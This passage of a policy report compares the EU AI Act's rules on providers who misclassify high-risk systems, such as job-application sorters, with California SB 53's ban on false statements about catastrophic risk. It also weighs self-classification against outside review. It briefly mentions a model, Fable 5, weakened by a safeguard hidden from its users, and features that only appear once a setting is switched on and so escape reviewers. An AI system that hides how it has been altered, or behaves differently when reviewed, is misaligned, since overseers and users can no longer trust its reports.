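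The authority can also immediately fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, whereas an honest mistake leads first to an order to correct it. Proving that a false label is deliberate is hard, as earlier sections described, but sales material may help. A provider that tells regulators its tool only files documents while telling customers it finds the best candidates has contradicted itself in writing. A dated assessment with evidence would help an honest provider show that it had reasons for its view at the time.

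The Act's maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. The maximum is smaller for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office, rather than national regulators, exclusive supervision of most systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by their provider or another company in the same group. A national regulator would normally still supervise an application sorter built on a model from outside the provider's group.

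### What deployers and applicants learn

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known risks, the human oversight needed and, where relevant, how to use the logs. An employer could use this information to decide how far to rely on a "strong match". But a single accuracy figure would not help much if nearly all applicants belong in "other".

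None of this applies to an exempted system, so an employer that buys one should ask for the same information in the contract, particularly what the tool does with the applications it doesn't put first.

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and has been in force since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes its four duties:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
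- Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026.
- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

Article 50 entitles an applicant interviewed by a chatbot to know that it is a chatbot. But it gives no such right to someone who emails her CV to an employer, because she doesn't deal directly with the tool that sorts the CVs. If the tool is high-risk, other articles require the employer to tell her that it helps make decisions about her, and may entitle her to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her. If the provider wrongly claims an exemption, she may never hear of the tool and so be unable to complain about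 it.

The first duty also doesn't require telling users which model is answering or whether a safeguard has weakened it. Fable 5's users already knew they were talking to an AI system, so a notice saying so wouldn't have revealed the hidden safeguard.

### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Frontier developers are those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

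A statement made in good faith isn't a violation if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that didn't check its statement can't rely on good faith alone. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

| | EU AI Act, Article 80 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What can be wrong | The classification of a system | A public or official statement |
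| Which risks | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill many people |
| An honest mistake | The provider must correct the classification | No violation if the statement was reasonable |

The two laws cover different cases. SB 53 could apply if a large developer announced that its model was below the developer's own danger threshold for cyberattacks when its tests had found the opposite. It wouldn't cover a false claim that a tool for sorting job applications is low-risk, because unfair hiring isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Article 80 could apply to a false statement about a model's hacking ability only if the statement concerned an exempted system.

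One advantage of SB 53 as a model for other laws is that it addresses misreporting directly, so a regulator can act on a misleading statement without first deciding which category the system belongs in. The law's weakness is that developers can reduce their legal exposure by saying less, although it does require large developers to publish their frameworks and certain facts about new models.

### Self-classification or outside review

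The best argument for letting providers classify their own systems is that they know what the systems do and can decide quickly. Most software used in a listed area is probably as harmless as a format converter, and requiring approval for every product would delay useful ones and occupy reviewers who could be examining riskier ones. There may also be too few reviewers. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because member states were late in setting up the bodies that assess and supervise those systems.

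The argument against letting providers classify their own systems is that they have the same conflict of interest as tool makers who label their own tools. A provider saves money if it decides that its system is exempt, and the people harmed by a mistake have no part in the decision. The classification also usually depends on how recruiters or officials will use the output, and knowing the code doesn't help much in predicting that.

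Fines offset this incentive only if checks are frequent enough. Suppose compliance would cost a provider €400,000 and there is a 5% chance that a regulator examines its exemption. The fine would have to exceed €8 million (400,000 / 0.05) for the expected fine for a false exemption to be higher than the cost of compliance. A large company could face a fine of that size. A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000, which is less than the cost of compliance even if the fine were certain. Having to correct the system once caught, and possibly losing customers, would add to the deterrent. Still, the maximum fine deters small providers least, and regulators are also least likely to notice them.

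Outside review before sale would remove some of the provider's influence, but a reviewer paid by the provider may want repeat business. A reviewer who sees only documents and a demonstration can also miss a function that appears only when one setting is switched on, as OpenAI's reviewers can with a tool submitted to its directory. An approval also goes out of date with the next update.

It seems better to let providers classify their own systems only when the task is easy to verify, such as changing file formats, and to require an outside check when a system sorts or ranks people. Providers have the most to gain from a generous reading of the rules in those cases, and the people affected are least able to detect a mistake. For everything else, regulators could examine a random sample of the exemptions in the database each year and publish how many were wrong.
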